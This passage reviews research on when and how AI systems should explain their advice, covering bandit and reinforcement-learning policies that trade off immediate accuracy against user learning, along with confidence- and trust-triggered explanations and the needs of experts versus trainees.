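A system that always picks the combination with the best prediction may never discover that another works better. Feng and Boyd-Graber used a method called LinUCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction. Suppose the system predicts 0.20 for highlights, which it has tried often, and 0.17 for similar questions, which it has rarely tried. If the bonuses are 0.01 and 0.06, the totals are 0.21 and 0.23, so the system shows the similar questions. Their bonus shrinks as the system tries them more.

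#### Experts and crowdworkers

Twenty trivia experts played a live tournament of 144 new questions, and 20 crowdworkers each answered 60 questions alone. Feng and Boyd-Graber compared the system's choices with showing every explanation, showing random combinations and showing only the Autopilot signal. They also had the AI play by itself, answering whenever the Autopilot signal indicated it should.

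The experts scored highest when the system chose their explanations. They beat both the AI playing alone and the experts who saw every explanation, and their lead over those experts grew during the game. Crowdworkers without explanations did much worse than the AI. When the system chose their explanations, crowdworkers roughly matched the AI, but they did only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw every explanation.

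The crowdworkers were spread over five conditions, so each condition had only about four people, and one strong player could have changed the ranking. The scores also measure immediate benefit, so we do not know whether anyone became better at the quiz without the AI.

With the experts, the system at first favoured the list of top guesses. It took about 60 questions to settle on a different order, which ranked highlights on the question first. The crowdworkers' session lasted only 60 questions, so it may have ended just as the system was learning what helped them.

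### Training for accuracy or for learning

Feng and Boyd-Graber's system learned only from the score on the current question. Reinforcement learning, a broader method, can also credit an action for later results, which makes it a natural choice for a system meant to teach. In 2024, Buçinca and colleagues used it to train one system to improve people's immediate decisions and another to improve their learning. Both systems learned offline, meaning from records of earlier users, and then stayed fixed.

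Their participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, with help from a simulated AI. One set was better because of a single concept: the person's goal, a medical condition, safety or exercise intensity.

#### State, actions and reward

The state is what the system knows before it chooses. It had five parts:

- which of the four concepts the question tested
- whether the person was high or low in need for cognition
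- whether she had done well on three unaided questions at the start
- whether she had done well so far on this concept
- whether the AI's recommendation was right.

The last four parts each had two possible values, so there were 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each state, the system could take one of four actions: give no help, show only an explanation, show a recommendation with an explanation, or offer both behind a button.

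The reward tells the system how good the result was:

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if she later correctly answers an unaided question on the same concept. Both are otherwise 0. The designer chooses λ, which is 0 if only immediate accuracy counts and 1 if only learning does.

#### Learning from 142 earlier users

To collect the records, the researchers gave 142 people 24 questions with varying help. Within a block, each person got the same kind of help with every question on a given concept, then answered one question on that concept without help. This let the researchers connect each person's unaided answer to the help they had received.

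They trained the systems with Q-learning. For each state *s* and action *a*, the program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the reward that will follow. It goes through the records and adjusts each estimate:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The state at the next question is *s*′, and "max" is the highest estimate among the actions available there. α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ sets how much weight future rewards get. Suppose the current estimate is 0.50, α is 0.1 and the reward is 1. If γ is 0, the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.55. If γ is 0.99 and the highest next estimate is 0.60, the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.50), or about 0.61.

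When optimizing for accuracy, the researchers set both λ and γ to 0, so this system looked no further ahead than the quiz system did. When optimizing for learning, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99. The finished policy, or rule for choosing help, takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

#### Where the policies disagree

| Person | AI's recommendation | Policy for accuracy | Policy for learning |
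|---|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | Right | Mostly recommendation and explanation | Most often explanation only |
| Low need for cognition | Wrong | No help, or help behind a button | Most often explanation only |
| High need for cognition | Right | Mostly recommendation and explanation | Often recommendation and explanation |
| High need for cognition | Wrong | Mostly no help | Often recommendation and explanation |

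The accuracy policy worked largely by hiding the AI when it was wrong. For people low in need for cognition, a button had almost the same effect, because they clicked it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

The learning policy gave much the same help whether the AI was right or wrong. Explanations in this task were true even when the recommendation was bad. For example, the AI might recommend running to someone who wanted to become more flexible, because it would make her exert herself as much as she could. Running is the wrong choice for her, but the fact about exertion is correct and could still help on a later question.

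Need for cognition affected which help the learning policy chose. When the researchers shuffled people's need-for-cognition labels 1,000 times and retrained the system, the difference between the two groups was rarely as large as the real one (*p* = 0.002). For the accuracy policy, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.10).

#### What happened with new users

In the first experiment, 316 people used the accuracy policy, the learning policy or an ordinary concurrent design. The second had 964 people and added three conditions: explanations only, random help, and a combined policy that gave accuracy and learning equal weight.

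In both experiments, people made better immediate decisions with the accuracy policy than with the concurrent design, whether their need for cognition was high or low. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the policy, compared with 71.4% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

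These gains depended on information no real system would have, because the state included whether the AI was right. With only two sets of exercises to choose from, that information was enough to identify the correct answer, so the system could have scored 100% without any human. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the state is unrealistic. Their results show how much people might gain from well-timed help, but a real system would have to rely on an imperfect estimate of its own accuracy.

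The learning policy's one success was in the first experiment, where people low in need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy policy (*p* = 0.02). But they did not learn significantly more than people who always got a recommendation and an explanation. The difference between the two policies may just mean that the accuracy policy taught people less, since it withheld help in nearly half of the states. People high in need for cognition learned about the same amount with every policy.

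The second experiment found no significant overall difference in learning at either level of need for cognition. The researchers suggest that people had too little practice, since the experiment had only 15 assisted questions, cut from 21 to make room for a longer test. They also point out that the explanations gave facts about exercise but did not teach people how to weigh a person's goals against her preferences.

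A separate comparison gives some support to the explanation-only design. People low in need for cognition learned more when they always saw explanations alone than when they always saw recommendations too (*p* = 0.04). They also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. They could do this without seeing its recommendation because a remark such as "pilates supports flexibility goals" reveals which set the AI favors. In the 2022 nutrition experiments, by contrast, people high in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than the other participants did.

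People's sense of how much they had learned was again misleading. In the second experiment, those high in need for cognition thought they had learned more with the accuracy and combined policies than with the learning policy, but their test scores showed no such difference.

### When the AI is unsure

A real system can use the AI's confidence as a substitute for knowing whether the AI is right. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) tried this on a simulated smartwatch, which has little room for text. The 44 participants watched first-person videos of everyday activities and imagined they were wearing the camera. The language model GPT-4 then suggested an action on the watch, such as opening a running playlist.

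One version explained each suggestion in ordinary sentences. Another used four icons with short labels for the wearer's goal, activity, location and the object in use. A third, adaptive version showed the icons automatically when confidence was low and otherwise hid them behind a button. The fourth gave no explanation.

People decided faster with the icons than with sentences and found the icons less effort to read. When the icons were always visible, people accepted suggestions at a rate about six or seven percentage points higher than with any other version. This is an improvement only if enough of the extra suggestions were good, which the acceptance rate does not show.

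People were less satisfied with the AI's suggestions in the adaptive version than when the icons were always visible, and no more satisfied than when they had no explanation. In interviews, 28 people wanted more control over the length of explanations, but 30 complained about the extra effort of using the adaptive version. It might help people notice bad suggestions, but the study measured acceptance and opinions, not whether their decisions were correct. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations, which also depended on the AI's confidence, had not improved accuracy.

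Confidence is also only a rough guide to whether the AI is right. Wang and colleagues calculated their confidence score by comparing several answers from the model. In a check of 27 videos, the score had a correlation of 0.56 with human judgements of whether the suggestion was correct. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 how confident it was, its replies showed no reliable relationship with those judgements.

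### When trust is too low or too high

A system can also decide when to explain based on the user's attitude. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026; first released in 2025) asked people after each question how much they trusted the AI, from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Everyone used a decide-first design, saw the AI's confidence along with its answer, and received outcome feedback.

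In a preliminary experiment with a simulated AI, doctors relied on the AI less appropriately when their trust in it was very low or very high. Doctors who initially disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis rejected it 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

The researchers then gave people a supporting explanation only when their trust was below 5. This reduced underreliance and improved decisions when trust was low. Showing the same kind of explanation every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate overall. When trust was above 8, the AI instead gave reasons its answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance.

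They also tested both kinds of explanation with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 laypeople in each group. The figures cover questions where people initially disagreed with the AI.

| Outcome | No change in help | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

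Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. People who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In another experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. A 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low, but it came before the recommendation, so people had nothing to consider while they waited.

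Outside an experiment, the system would also have to estimate how much people trust it. Asking them after every decision would soon become tiresome. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the answers so far, but none was good at detecting when trust was low or high.

Low trust is sometimes correct, too. If someone distrusts an AI because she has noticed that it is often wrong, a persuasive explanation could make her trust it too much. The researchers suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual reliability in future, which would be a better trigger for explanations than low trust alone.

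### Experts and trainees

None of these triggers depends on whether someone is still learning the job. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who used AI at work, including six doctors. They report that experts wanted brief signals they could check against their own judgement, while less experienced workers needed fuller reasons that showed them how to think through a case. A radiologist complained that existing systems show everyone the same thing. Another doctor said the tools had been too opaque to learn from during her training, so she had developed her judgement in other ways first.

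This distinction is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Lee and colleagues illustrated it with only these two doctors and did not test whether trainees learn more from longer explanations. People may also ask for explanations that don't help them learn.

If the distinction holds, a system would need to change its help as a person improves. The 2024 state supported this in a simple way by recording how well someone had done on each concept. But it counted answers given with the AI's help, so a person who copied good advice could look more knowledgeable than they were.

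### Why learning is hard to optimise

A system trained for accuracy gets feedback after every answer if the right answer is known, but a system trained for learning gets it only once the person works alone. In the 2024 records, the reward for all four assisted questions on a concept in each block depended on a single unaided question, which a guess would get right half the time.

The data were also sparse. The 142 people made 3,408 decisions in the assisted blocks, or about 13 for each of the 256 combinations of state and action. That may be enough to learn that wrong advice does harm, but small differences in learning would be easy to miss. Longer tests would help, though they take time away from practice, as the second experiment showed. Having people decide before they see any AI help would provide an unaided answer on every case.

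Exploration can also harm users, because finding out which help works sometimes means giving help that turns out to be worse. In a quiz, a person might lose a few points, but in a hospital, it could mean withholding a correct diagnosis. Offline training protects later users by running the experiment on an earlier group, who still receive help chosen partly at random. A hospital could limit the choice to options that doctors already consider acceptable, but the system could then learn only about those options.

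What a system learns may not apply to other tasks or users. Feng and Boyd-Graber tested theirs on one game and could not train a single version for both experts and crowdworkers, because the game was too hard for crowdworkers without help. The 2024 policies refer to four concepts in choosing exercise, so using them for a task such as diagnosis would require new states and new data. The general pattern of hiding bad advice to improve accuracy and showing true facts to improve learning might apply to other tasks. But the advantage of the learning policy disappeared when the researchers changed only the number of practice and test questions, so we should not assume it would hold on a different task.

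Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide how much accuracy to give up now for skill later. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should set the objective themselves instead of having managers impose it. They also warn that employers could misuse the information used to personalise explanations, for example by treating workers unfairly because they score low on motivation to think.
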